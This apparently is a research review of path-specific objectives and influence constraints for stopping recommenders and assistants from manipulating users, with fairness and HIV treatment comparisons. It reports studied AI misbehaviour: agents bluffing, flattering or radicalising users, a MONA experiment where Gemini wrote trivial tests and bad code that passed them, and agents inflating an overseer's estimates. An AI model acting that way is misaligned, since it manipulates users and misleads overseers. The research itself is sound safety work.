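An ordinary recommender starts the conspiracy series, which earns 7 clicks in total. A recommender trained on a path-specific objective gets no credit for the 4 later clicks, so it shows the angry commentary. This still changes the user's views, even though the recommender gains nothing from the change. To get the local news, the designer needs an influence constraint, which limits how much the recommender's action may actually change the user. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them.

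An impact measure can limit how much an agent changes people's preferences by penalising it if those preferences end up different from what they would have been under some safe action. But *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) points out that this penalty gives the agent an incentive to control preferences. The agent can avoid the penalty by keeping people close to the baseline, for instance by discouraging a user from developing a new interest. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to change people or to keep them the same. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describe an agent under an impact measure as trying to avoid change, and one with a path-specific objective as not trying to cause it.

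Training an agent not to try to change users does little to prevent echo chambers, where a user's clicks and the agent's recommendations reinforce each other without anyone intending it. Ward and colleagues accept this and suggest combining path-specific objectives with other methods, but they warn that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

### Earlier versions of the idea

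The idea is older than the name. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah that an agent could pursue a goal while ignoring whatever its action achieves through Z. Taylor's main example of such a channel is a shutdown button. If d and d′ are two ways of choosing actions, possibly at random, the score is

v_d(d′) = E[Y(a, Z(a′))], with a drawn from d′ and a′ drawn from d

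A way of acting d is optimal if no alternative d′ scores higher than d. The baseline is therefore the agent's own behaviour, so the agent has to find behaviour that is the best response to itself.

This can have odd results. In an example from the comments on Taylor's post, an agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent who sees the output copies it. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if the two outputs differ, so it always gets 0. Taylor's rule treats the opponent's output as fixed, so an agent that always outputs 0 would appear to do better by switching to 1, and vice versa. The optimal choice under the rule is to flip a coin, which scores 0.5 but still actually earns 0. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a baseline that does not depend on the agent's current policy, because standard training algorithms may otherwise fail to converge. They also extend the idea to agents that act over many steps.

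Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals are versions of the same objective. Rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of the user's preferences amounts to fixing Z at its starting value. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took, so it can't improve that feedback by tampering. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these methods make an agent safe only if the state they protect is stable, and that earlier papers had not stated this assumption.

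### Deception and language models

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt and two co-authors used causal graphs to define deception. Under their definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund tested whether a path-specific objective prevents deception in two small games.

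In one game, a player is strong 90% of the time and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak player is to retreat. A weak player that retreats is attacked and scores 1, while one that bluffs by defending scores 2. Sahbane and colleagues removed the effect of the player's choice on the opponent's decision during training. A weak player then got no points for bluffing and 1 for retreating, so it learned to retreat honestly.

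In the other game, a player knows a hidden number and sends a signal to someone who bets on it. The player usually gets points when the bet is correct, but 10% of the time it would get more from a particular wrong bet. All of the player's reward depends on the other person's bet, so when training removed the reward that came through that bet, every signal scored the same and the player learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues had better results with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. The shielded player learned the best honest policy in both games. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and the check goes through every possible situation, which may be impractical outside a toy game.

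The second game is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a helpful assistant this way. A tutor works by changing what a student believes, and Sahbane and colleagues note that removing every path through another person's decisions rules out teaching and honest persuasion along with deception.

Nobody appears to have published a language model trained on a path-specific objective. The closest work, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same graph test to design a training method. At each step, the agent gets the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but no credit for later rewards. It therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

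In one experiment with MONA, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then bad code that passed them. It earned less reward in training with MONA but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

MONA removes the incentive to influence the future, but the agent can still gain by influencing the overseer. The overseer's estimate depends on what the overseer believes, so the agent benefits from making an action look more useful than it is. MONA also doesn't stop a model from flattering a user in a single answer. Removing an incentive from reinforcement learning does not guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have learned other goals elsewhere in its training.

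Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, use a counterfactual baseline with language models, but to block users' influence on the model rather than the model's influence on users. Users can often get a model to agree with them by sounding confident, even when they offer no evidence. Yang and Yeung compare the model's answer under this pressure with the answer it would have given without it, and use the second to correct the first. Real evidence can still change the model's answer. The method needs no extra training, and it worked in three families of models. The forbidden path leads from a person to the model's output, much as the one at the hotline leads from a family's race to the agency's decision.

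## Are the two the same problem mathematically?

The forbidden paths in the two cases lie on opposite sides of the decision. The hotline agency's paths run from race to the decision, and some continue to the outcome, while the path the assistant's developer wants to block starts at the decision. The developer also has to choose between limiting how much the agent changes people and removing what it gains by changing them.

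Let π be a policy, and let Y(π) and Z(π) be the outcome and the human state when π makes the decisions. If Z is either 0 or 1, the three problems look like this:

| Method | Quantity to maximise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fair policy | E[Y(π)] | E[A(s, M(s′))] − E[A(s′)] = 0 |
| Influence constraint | E[Y(π)] | E[Z(π)] − E[Z(a′)] ≤ α |
| Path-specific objective | E[Y(π, Z(a′))] | None |

A fair policy limits what the decision depends on. For the hotline, the table shows a limit on the direct effect of race on the decision, and Nabi and colleagues add a similar limit for the outcome. An influence constraint instead limits what the decision changes, here by letting the chance that Z = 1 rise by at most α above its level under the reference action. A path-specific objective changes only the number that the policy maximises and sets neither kind of limit.

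### What a decision responds to

Everitt and colleagues have a graph test for what an agent has an incentive to control and another for what an optimal decision depends on. A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable would sometimes change the decision. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and so their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The test for a response incentive begins by deleting every arrow that brings the decision no useful information, here the one from gender. A response incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision. One still leads from race through high school to the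 prediction, so the best predictor can depend on race even though it is not given race as an input.

Counterfactual fairness is a strict condition under which the chance of each decision about a person would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Requiring counterfactual fairness therefore lowers the best achievable performance when there is a response incentive; otherwise, at least one optimal policy is already fair. The university can remove the incentive by hiding applicants' high schools from the predictor, but in this small graph the predictor then sees only gender and can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

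The hotline constraint is weaker than counterfactual fairness in two ways. It allows race to affect the decision through M, and it compares averages instead of individuals. Everitt and colleagues leave a path-specific version of their test to future work, so the agency can't use their theorem to determine when its own constraint will reduce its policy's performance.

A designer usually wants an assistant to respond to a user's preferences, but not to control them. If the designer applied the strict fairness rule with preferences in place of race, the assistant would have to recommend the same restaurants to vegetarians and to people who love steak, and the rule would not stop those recommendations from changing what people like to eat. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a shutdown button, which a safe system should respond to.

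### Choosing HIV drugs as if adherence stayed the same

Two of the hotline paper's three authors had published a method much closer to the assistant's problem a year earlier, in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018). The paper concerns HIV treatment, where antiretroviral drugs work fully only if patients keep taking them. Toxic side effects lead some patients to miss doses, so when patients on a drug do badly, the drug may be weak, or it may be strong but hard to take. Nabi and colleagues therefore look for the treatment rule that would work best if adherence, meaning how reliably patients take their drugs, did not depend on which drug they received.

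Let f be a rule that chooses a treatment from a patient's background X, let Z be adherence, and let a′ be a reference treatment that is easy to take. A path-specific treatment policy maximises

E[Y(f(X), Z(a′), X)]

For a single decision, this is the same expression that Farquhar and colleagues maximise, with a drug in place of the assistant's message and adherence in place of the user's preferences. Neither problem has a constraint, and in both, the formula for one mediator gives the average score of any rule.

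The HIV study used records of more than 50,000 previously untreated patients in Nigeria. Doctors started each patient on one of five standard drug combinations and followed up every six months for at least a year. The outcome was the logarithm of the patient's CD4 count, an immune measure that is higher in healthier people. Adherence counted as good if the patient had drugs available on at least 95% of days. In the main analysis, Nabi and colleagues held adherence and laboratory signs of toxicity at their reference values.

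They compared these policies with overall policies, which maximise the drugs' whole effect, and used four methods to find each kind. Two of them, Q-learning and value search, also appear in the hotline paper. The G-formula models each variable in turn and combines the results, while G-estimation models only a treatment's effect relative to a reference treatment. The two-decision analyses used CD4 counts after a year, and the one-decision analyses used counts after six months. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

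| Method | Decisions | Existing treatment | Path-specific policy | Overall policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | Two | 5.64 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | Two | 5.64 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | One | 5.54 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | One | 5.54 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

The path-specific policy scored higher with three of the methods and lower with G-estimation, and the intervals overlap in every row. When Nabi and colleagues held only adherence at its reference value, the Q-learning score for the path-specific policy fell to 7.00 (interval 4.82 to 7.19).

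The highest scores also look implausibly high. If the logarithms are natural, as their size suggests, a score of 7.34 corresponds to a typical CD4 count of about 1,540, compared with about 280 under the existing treatment. Nabi and colleagues give the normal range as 500 to 1,500. They say results like these are hard to validate and sensitive to modelling assumptions, which is why they used several methods. The study shows how to compute such a policy, but it is weak evidence about which drugs to prescribe.

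### Patients do not get the reference adherence

Nabi and colleagues suggest that path-specific policies may score higher because some of the more effective drugs are also harder to take. Suppose 40% of patients take a strong drug properly, and it works for 90% of them. A mild drug is taken properly by 80% and works for 60% of them. Neither drug helps anyone else, so the strong drug actually helps 36% of patients and the mild one helps 48%. If the mild drug is the reference, the strong drug's path-specific score uses the mild drug's 80% rate of proper use, which gives 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. A path-specific policy therefore prescribes the strong drug and scores 72%, although only 36% of patients get better.

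The figure of 7.34 has the same problem. It describes a world in which patients receive the drugs the policy chooses but tolerate and take them as they would the reference treatment. No policy can do better in the real world than the best overall policy, so if the Q-learning models are right, patients whose doctors followed the path-specific policy would average at most 6.89. The study doesn't estimate how far below that they might fall.

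The two objectives can also lead to different prescriptions. In the value search, Nabi and colleagues used a patient's CD4 count to choose between two groups of drugs. The best cut-off was 550 for the path-specific policy and 250 for the overall policy. In one pair of simplified flowcharts for policies with two decisions, the overall policy used a patient's earlier adherence to choose the second treatment, and the path-specific policy did not. They found this unsurprising because adherence varies less in a world where everyone takes their drugs as if on the reference treatment. But a doctor who followed the path-specific flowchart would ignore whether a patient had stopped taking the pills.

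An earlier paper on the method, *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018), recommends such policies for settings "where adherence levels can be controlled to a reference level". A clinic might achieve this by having staff watch patients take their pills. In medicine, somebody can therefore plan to make the imagined world real. The developer of an assistant has no such plan, and users' preferences will keep changing in response to what the assistant does. A doctor would treat a gap between the score and what really happens as a warning, but the developer's method depends on that gap.

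### Four ways to serve a customer

Suppose a shop's assistant can treat each customer in one of four ways. Let Z be 1 if the customer ends up preferring the shop's own brand and 0 otherwise. That preference is worth 6 to the shop in later sales, so the reward is Y = direct pay + 6Z. The reference action is plain advice.

| Action | Direct pay | Chance that Z = 1 | Real average reward | Path-specific score |
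|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Good service | 3 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Flattery | 4 | 0.95 | 9.7 | 4.6 |

If flattery isn't available, an ordinary agent chooses persuasion and earns 6.4. A path-specific agent scores every action as if the chance that Z = 1 were 0.1, as it is with plain advice. This adds 0.6 to the direct reward of each action, so good service scores highest, at 3.6. An influence constraint that lets the chance rise by at most 0.1 also leads to good service, so nobody could tell from the agents' behaviour which of these two methods the developer had used.

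The two constraints lead to different choices when flattery is an option. Flattery has the highest direct reward, so the path-specific agent chooses it, with a score of 4.6, and 95% of customers come away preferring the shop's brand. That is more influence than the ordinary agent had when it used persuasion. The influence constraint forbids flattery, and an agent under that constraint still provides good service. The path-specific agent would choose flattery however small its advantage in direct reward, even if that reward were 3.01, because the agent's score includes no penalty for changing people.

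A fair policy can flatter everyone, because the constraint applies only to the effect of a customer's race or sex on how the assistant treats them, and treating everyone the same way involves no such effect. Conversely, a path-specific agent can discriminate. Suppose flattery brings in 4 from men but only 2 from women, while everything else stays the same. The path-specific agent will then flatter men and give women good service, so a customer's sex directly affects the decision. A developer who wants both fair treatment and no gain from influence therefore has to impose both constraints.

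### The price of influence

The path-specific score of an action is its real reward minus what the agent gains by changing Z:

Y(a, Z(a′)) = Y(a, Z(a)) − [Y(a, Z(a)) − Y(a, Z(a′))]

In the shop, this works like a penalty on influence. Since Z is worth 6, the penalty is 6 times any increase in the chance that Z = 1. Flattery increases that chance by 0.85, so the penalty is 5.1 and the score is 9.7 − 5.1 = 4.6.

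An influence constraint can also work through a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, but the developer sets it as high as necessary to keep influence within the limit. The penalty must be more than about 3.1 to make persuasion worse than good service, and more than about 7.3 to make flattery worse. The path-specific objective's implicit penalty of 6 is high enough for persuasion but too low for flattery, which is why the two methods agreed before flattery was available.

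As a side effect, a charge above 6 gives the agent an incentive to keep customers from coming to prefer the shop's brand, because the charge is larger than the gain from that change. Ward and colleagues warned of this kind of incentive when they discussed impact measures. At exactly 6, the charge and the gain cancel out, so the agent has no incentive either to cause or to prevent the change.

### Capping a side effect

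*Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) solves a medical problem with the same form as the influence constraint. Here Z is an adverse event. A cancer treatment, for example, should destroy as much of the tumour as possible without harming healthy tissue too much. The paper's method, PLUC, looks for the policy with the best real outcome among those that raise the probability of the adverse event by at most α compared with treating nobody.

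PLUC produces many candidate policies by varying the penalty on the adverse event. It then uses separate data to estimate each candidate's benefit and risk, and discards any candidate if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is over the limit. It picks the remaining candidate with the highest lower bound on benefit. If no candidate passes, it recommends treating nobody.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested PLUC on simulated datasets of 3,000 to 18,000 patients, with α set to 0.1. As the datasets grew, its policies came closer to those of a version that knew the true effects. An older method failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main simulation, and it sometimes achieved better outcomes by exceeding the limit.

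Two features of PLUC would cause problems if it were applied to an assistant. First, it assumes that treatment never makes the adverse event less likely, but an assistant can push political views in either direction, and neither direction is the adverse one. Second, it relies on an average, which might not move at all if the assistant pushed half its users to the left and half to the right.

The limit also applies to the average across all patients. Suppose the shop's developer allows an average increase of 0.15 in the chance that Z = 1. The best policy then gives good service to 14 customers in 15 and flatters the fifteenth. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could learn to pick out the 2% of simulated users who were open to manipulation, and an average limit might permit this targeting. To protect each user, the developer would need a separate limit for each person, or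 at least for each type of person. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues cite earlier work that limits individual risk, though mostly for randomised trials.

### Choosing an advertisement by its direct effect

Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, apply the path-specific objective to the different task of finding the best of several options by trying them. Their algorithm chooses which option to try next and stops once it can identify, with a fixed level of confidence, the one with the highest E[Y(a, Z(a′))].

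The algorithm was tested on about 3.16 million displays of online ads, with clicks as the outcome and the visibility of the ad's position on the page as Z. The ad with the highest click rate was in the top position 23.7% of the time. When the algorithm scored every ad as if it had the reference ad's mix of positions, a different ad scored highest, and it had been in the top position only 9.9% of the time. The algorithm needed a median of 12,928 trials to find that ad, compared with 21,248 when it tried all the options equally often.

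One of their simulations closely resembles the choice between persuasion and good service. The persuasion option succeeds 69% of the time, mainly because it puts 70% of people into a state in which they say yes 90% of the time. Only 5% of people are in that state under the reference option, and using that figure in place of 70% lowers the persuasion option's score to 23.5%. An ordinary algorithm chose the persuasion option. The path-specific algorithm chose an option that scored slightly above 23.5% and left people's state as it was under the reference option.

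In another simulation, the winner depended on which option served as the reference. This can't happen in the shop because direct pay and the value of Z are added together, so changing the reference would shift every score equally. It can happen when the two interact, for example if customers who already prefer the shop's brand also respond better to flattery.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest applying the objective to advertisements that get clicks by confusing people, and to medical treatments that work partly through a fever or another adverse reaction. They say that a doctor who maximises the direct effect gets the most benefit from treatment "while avoiding pathways through these adverse mediators". But the objective leaves out only the benefit that comes through the fever. The treatment with the largest direct effect may also cause the worst fevers, just as flattery had both the highest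 direct reward and the most influence. A doctor who wants fewer patients to have fevers needs a limit like the one in PLUC. In an example about policies to reduce inflation, Shrivastava and colleagues also concede that real interventions generally cannot produce the direct effect alone.

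## Where does the causal model come from, and can the effect be estimated?

In the shop example, the developer could look up every probability in a table, but in practice someone has to estimate them. A doctor who wants a path-specific treatment policy has patient records that include the mediator, but an assistant's developer rarely has any record of what users want or believe. And when an agent acts over several steps, even unlimited experiments may not be enough to calculate its path-specific score.

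### Who draws the graph

In the HIV study, Nabi and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves. They put the variables in time order: the patient's background, the first drug, toxicity and adherence over the next six months, the CD4 count at the end of that period, and then the same sequence for the second drug. The graph doesn't rule out any effect of an earlier variable on a later one. It also allows for an unrecorded factor that affects a patient's health throughout, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor affecting health also affects adherence or the doctor's choice of drug. A clinician could object that depression, for example, might make patients both less healthy and less likely to take their pills.

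The records measured adherence by drug supply, which is imperfect because people can have pills and not take them. Nabi and colleagues could still use this measure to model how adherence depends on treatment. Their value search also used a model of how doctors choose drugs and another of how health depends on drugs and adherence. With enough data, its estimates are right if any two of the three models are correct.

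Farquhar and colleagues could look up their users' preferences because the simulator stored them as a table of numbers. A company with real users has only their clicks, ratings and messages, and would have to infer preferences from those.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

An effect is identifiable if the available data and the causal assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which path-specific effects are identifiable for a researcher who can run every possible experiment on the recorded variables.

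The proof uses two models of how a treatment affects a variable R that is either 0 or 1. In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of people without the treatment and for one third of people with it. In the first model, the treatment changes R for everyone, from 1 to 0 for two thirds of people and from 0 to 1 for the rest. In the second, it changes R for only a third of people, from 1 to 0. No experiment can distinguish these models, because we can observe each person's R with the treatment or without it, but not both.

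The difference matters if R affects the outcome Y along two paths and the researcher wants to block one of them. The researcher then has to use the value R would have without the treatment on the blocked path and its value with the treatment on the open path. In one version of the example, the probability that Y = 1 with one path blocked is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like R a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it takes one value along one path and a different value along another. A variable is a recanting witness if an open path leads to it from the cause, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome.

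The main example is AZT, an HIV drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many antibiotics as they would have taken without it. This effect is not identifiable because pneumonia is a recanting witness: it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

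Avin and colleagues prove that an effect with a recanting witness cannot be identified from experiments without further assumptions, such as that all the equations are linear. An effect without a recanting witness is identifiable if the graph has no hidden common causes. They also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the cut arrows start at the cause itself. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states this as a rule that each arrow out of the treatment can carry only one value of the treatment.

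A single recanting witness can make more than one effect impossible to estimate. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* considers a treatment that affects an outcome along four paths through two intermediate variables. Separating the four effects takes five nested counterfactuals. Only one of the five cannot be identified, but two of the four effects depend on it.

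Even without a recanting witness, estimating the effect requires an assumption that connects the two worlds. The one-mediator formula assumes that, among people with the same background, the outcome someone would have under action a with the mediator at z is independent of the value their mediator would have had under a′. This kind of assumption is known as cross-world independence, and no experiment can check it directly. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) relies on an assumption of this kind to identify nested counterfactuals.

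*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) splits the treatment into components that can be set separately, as a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so it doesn't need to compare counterfactual worlds. A path-specific effect can then be identified if and only if the effect of setting the components separately can be. For an assistant, this would require a message whose effect on preferences could be switched off without changing its other effects.

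### Treatment and influence over two steps

The multi-stage HIV policy and the path-specific objective cut different arrows. Let A₁ and A₂ be the first and second drugs, Z₁ and Z₂ adherence in each period, X₁ the patient's health after six months, and Y the final CD4 count. The patient's background X₀ affects everything. To score a policy that chooses drugs f₁ and f₂, Nabi and colleagues calculate the variables in this order:

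1. Z₁ as it would be under the reference drug a₁′.
2. X₁ as it would be under the chosen drug f₁, with that Z₁.
3. Z₂ as it would be under the reference drugs a₁′ and a₂′, with that Z₁ and that X₁.
4. Y as it would be under f₁ and f₂, with all the values above.

In step 3, later adherence responds to the patient's health under the drug they actually received. If a strong drug makes patients feel better by six months, and feeling better changes how reliably they take their pills, the policy gets credit for the result. So the path A₁ → X₁ → Z₂ → Y stays open even though it runs through adherence. All the cut arrows start at a treatment, and each variable has only one value throughout the calculation. There is therefore no recanting witness, and the average score can be calculated from the records:

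Σ E[Y | f₁, f₂, x₀, x₁, z₁, z₂] p(z₂ | a₁′, a₂′, x₀, x₁, z₁) p(x₁ | f₁, x₀, z₁) p(z₁ | a₁′, x₀) p(x₀)

The sum runs over every combination of background, health and adherence.

Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrow from X₁ to Z₂. Step 3 then uses the X₁ that would have followed from the reference action, while step 4 still uses the X₁ that follows from the agent's own action. This makes X₁ a recanting witness, so experiments alone can't identify the objective beyond one step.

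They mistakenly describe the HIV study as focusing on problems with a single time step. Its first three theorems cover any number of stages, and its main analysis had two. The two methods differ in identifiability because they cut different arrows.

Suppose an assistant can suggest that a user join a cycling club. Without the suggestion, 30% of users join, and with it, 60% do. Everyone who joins comes to want expensive equipment, and nobody else does. The shop earns 10 from each member. If the developer copies the HIV method and cuts only the arrow from the suggestion to the user's wants, the suggestion scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and saying nothing scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. The score is identifiable, but the assistant still has an incentive to change what people want by getting them to join the club.

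The path-specific objective counts users who would join after the suggestion only if they would also have wanted the equipment, and so joined, without it. If the suggestion puts nobody off, this group is 30% of users and the score is 3, the same as for saying nothing. If it puts off everyone who would have joined without it, the group is empty and the score is 0. The score could also be anywhere in between. Experiments can measure that 60% of users join with the suggestion and 30% without it, but not how many would join in both cases.

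The developer could get an identifiable score with no such incentive by removing the arrow from the suggestion to club membership. But then the assistant would get no credit for any benefits of joining, such as friends or exercise. MONA has a similar drawback because it gives no credit for later rewards.

### Running both worlds in a simulator

A simulator can calculate an effect that experiments can't, because its designer writes the equations for each user, including the random numbers that decide whether the user joins the club. The designer first runs the simulation with the reference action and records Z at each step. The designer then reruns it with the agent's action and the same random numbers, replacing Z with the recorded values, and adds up the reward.

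This always produces a single score, but the programmer's assumptions determine the overlap between the two groups of users. One simulator could score the club suggestion 3 and another 0, and both could match the results of every experiment the developer has run.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how Z would have changed may be inaccurate, but argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive. A bad estimate may still lead the agent to make poor choices. A bad estimate of adherence is a bigger problem for a doctor, because a path-specific treatment policy is meant to find the drug that works best in the imagined world.

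Interventional effects are a weaker substitute that doesn't require knowing how the two worlds overlap. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, use them to choose treatments. Each person is assigned a mediator value drawn at random from the values that people with the same background would have under the reference treatment. In the club example, each user is given a 30% chance of wanting the equipment, whether or not they join, so the suggestion scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8.

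Calculating this score requires only the two percentages. Interventional effects need no cross-world assumption, and they can be used even when the action affects a variable, such as club membership, that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. The assistant also gains nothing by changing what users want. Farquhar and colleagues similarly draw Z from the distribution that a reference policy would produce, given the current state.

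But the interventional score describes an odd population, in which club members are no more likely than anyone else to want equipment. Saying nothing therefore scores only 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9, although it really earns 3. The suggestion scores twice as much because it doubles membership. The path-specific objective would score the two equally if the suggestion never put anyone off.

Dolmatov and colleagues also cover only a single decision. A policy like the one in the HIV study holds one mediator at its reference value while others respond to the treatment. For this, they must also assume that the treatment's effect along the other paths doesn't depend on what the held mediator would have been. They call this much stronger than their other assumptions and recommend the method for mediators that are only weakly associated with the rest. People's preferences rarely meet that condition, because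 they are tied to the rest of their lives.

### Learning how preferences change

All of these methods need some way of estimating Z. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn how users' preferences change. They used the kind of data a real recommender service has, namely the lists of items users saw and the items they chose.

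Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from past lists and choices. The true preferences were unknown, so they combined the network's estimate with an assumed rule that people choose somewhat randomly but are more likely to pick items that suit their preferences. They trained the network to produce estimates that made the recorded choices probable under this rule. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they estimate a user's preferences with the network, simulate a choice from the new recommender's list, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

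Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users drifted towards preferences that the recommender made easy to satisfy. In two regions of the space of possible preferences, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. They simulated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, trained the network on 7,500 and tested it on the other 2,500. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true equations, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong.

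Next, they trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with the network standing in for users. The penalised version had two "safe shift" penalties for moving users away from preferences that Carroll and colleagues considered relatively safe. One used the preferences each user started with, and the other used the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. With these penalties, the recommender maximised the sum of three scores, which measured how engaging the chosen items were under the user's actual preferences and how engaging they would have been under each of the two safe alternatives.

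The last of these scores resembles Y(a, Z(a′)), since it is based on how well the agent's results satisfy preferences the agent didn't influence. But the first still rewards engagement that comes from changing the user, so this objective weakens the incentive to change the user without removing it.

Carroll and colleagues evaluated each recommender twice, once with the true equations and once with the learned model. The table shows the sum of the three scores for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

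| Trained on | Penalties | Score under true dynamics | Score estimated by learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The recommender trained with penalties on the learned model did almost as well as the one trained on the true users, though its engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48 under users' actual preferences. Penalised recommenders also ranked above unpenalised ones under the learned model, as they did under the true equations.

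However, the learned model greatly overestimated the scores of the unpenalised recommenders. For the one trained on the learned model itself, the estimate was more than double the true score. Most of that error came from the comparison with random recommendations, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A developer who used the model to decide whether an unpenalised recommender was safe enough would have underestimated how far it moved people.

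Carroll and colleagues warn that real preferences may change in more complicated ways, for example because people's beliefs about the world change, and that learning how they change might take far more data. They also chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would lead to manipulation. A developer could check how accurately the model predicts real users' choices, and in the simulation this accuracy was a good sign of whether the choice rule was right. But the developer still couldn't observe the preferences themselves, and Carroll and colleagues concede that people may not have fixed preferences at all.

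### The scoring model and the agent's model

Carroll and colleagues used the same learned model to train the recommender and to calculate its penalties. An advanced agent may have its own model, learned from text or earlier training, that makes different predictions from the one its developer uses to score it.

Suppose an assistant knows from its earlier training that flattery wins lasting loyalty, but the scoring model doesn't include this effect. If the developer calculates the whole reward with Z at its reference value, the assistant's extra knowledge doesn't increase its reward. But if the developer instead takes later sales from real customers' accounts, because they seem more reliable than simulated ones, those sales already reflect any change in what the customers want. The assistant then gets credit for the influence that the objective was supposed to exclude. An assistant that understands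 people better than the scoring model does may be good at finding such rewards.

The developer could instead have the agent calculate the objective with its own model. The agent would then decide what users would have wanted under the reference action, and its mistakes would affect its choices. Someone would also have to find the part of the agent's model that represents preferences and hold it at its reference value.

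Watching the agent may not reveal what its model predicts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses whether to treat patients, whose outcomes also depend on their blood pressure. The AI is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each decision in its training environment. The paper gives two internal models that both satisfy this condition but make different predictions for when another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. In the first model, 80% of patients then do well with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 40% do well with it and 80% without it. The AI would make the same choices in training with either model, but opposite choices once blood pressure was fixed.

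A path-specific objective also fixes a variable that normally responds to the agent's action, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what the agent's model predicts when preferences are held at their reference value. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or unfair.

### Do capable agents have to learn a causal model?

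If capable agents must learn accurate models of the world, a designer might be able to extract one and use it to calculate the objective. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to support this. It proves that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, those decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward. The model is extracted by varying the environment and finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes.

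But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its reward by changing the environment. This is true of a system that labels medical images but not of a recommender that gets more clicks by changing its users' tastes, so the result doesn't cover manipulation.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop this restriction. They consider agents that can pursue a wide range of goals made up of several steps. By asking such an agent to choose between two incompatible goals, they can infer which one was more likely to succeed, and from many such choices they can estimate the probability p that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in p is at most

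√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

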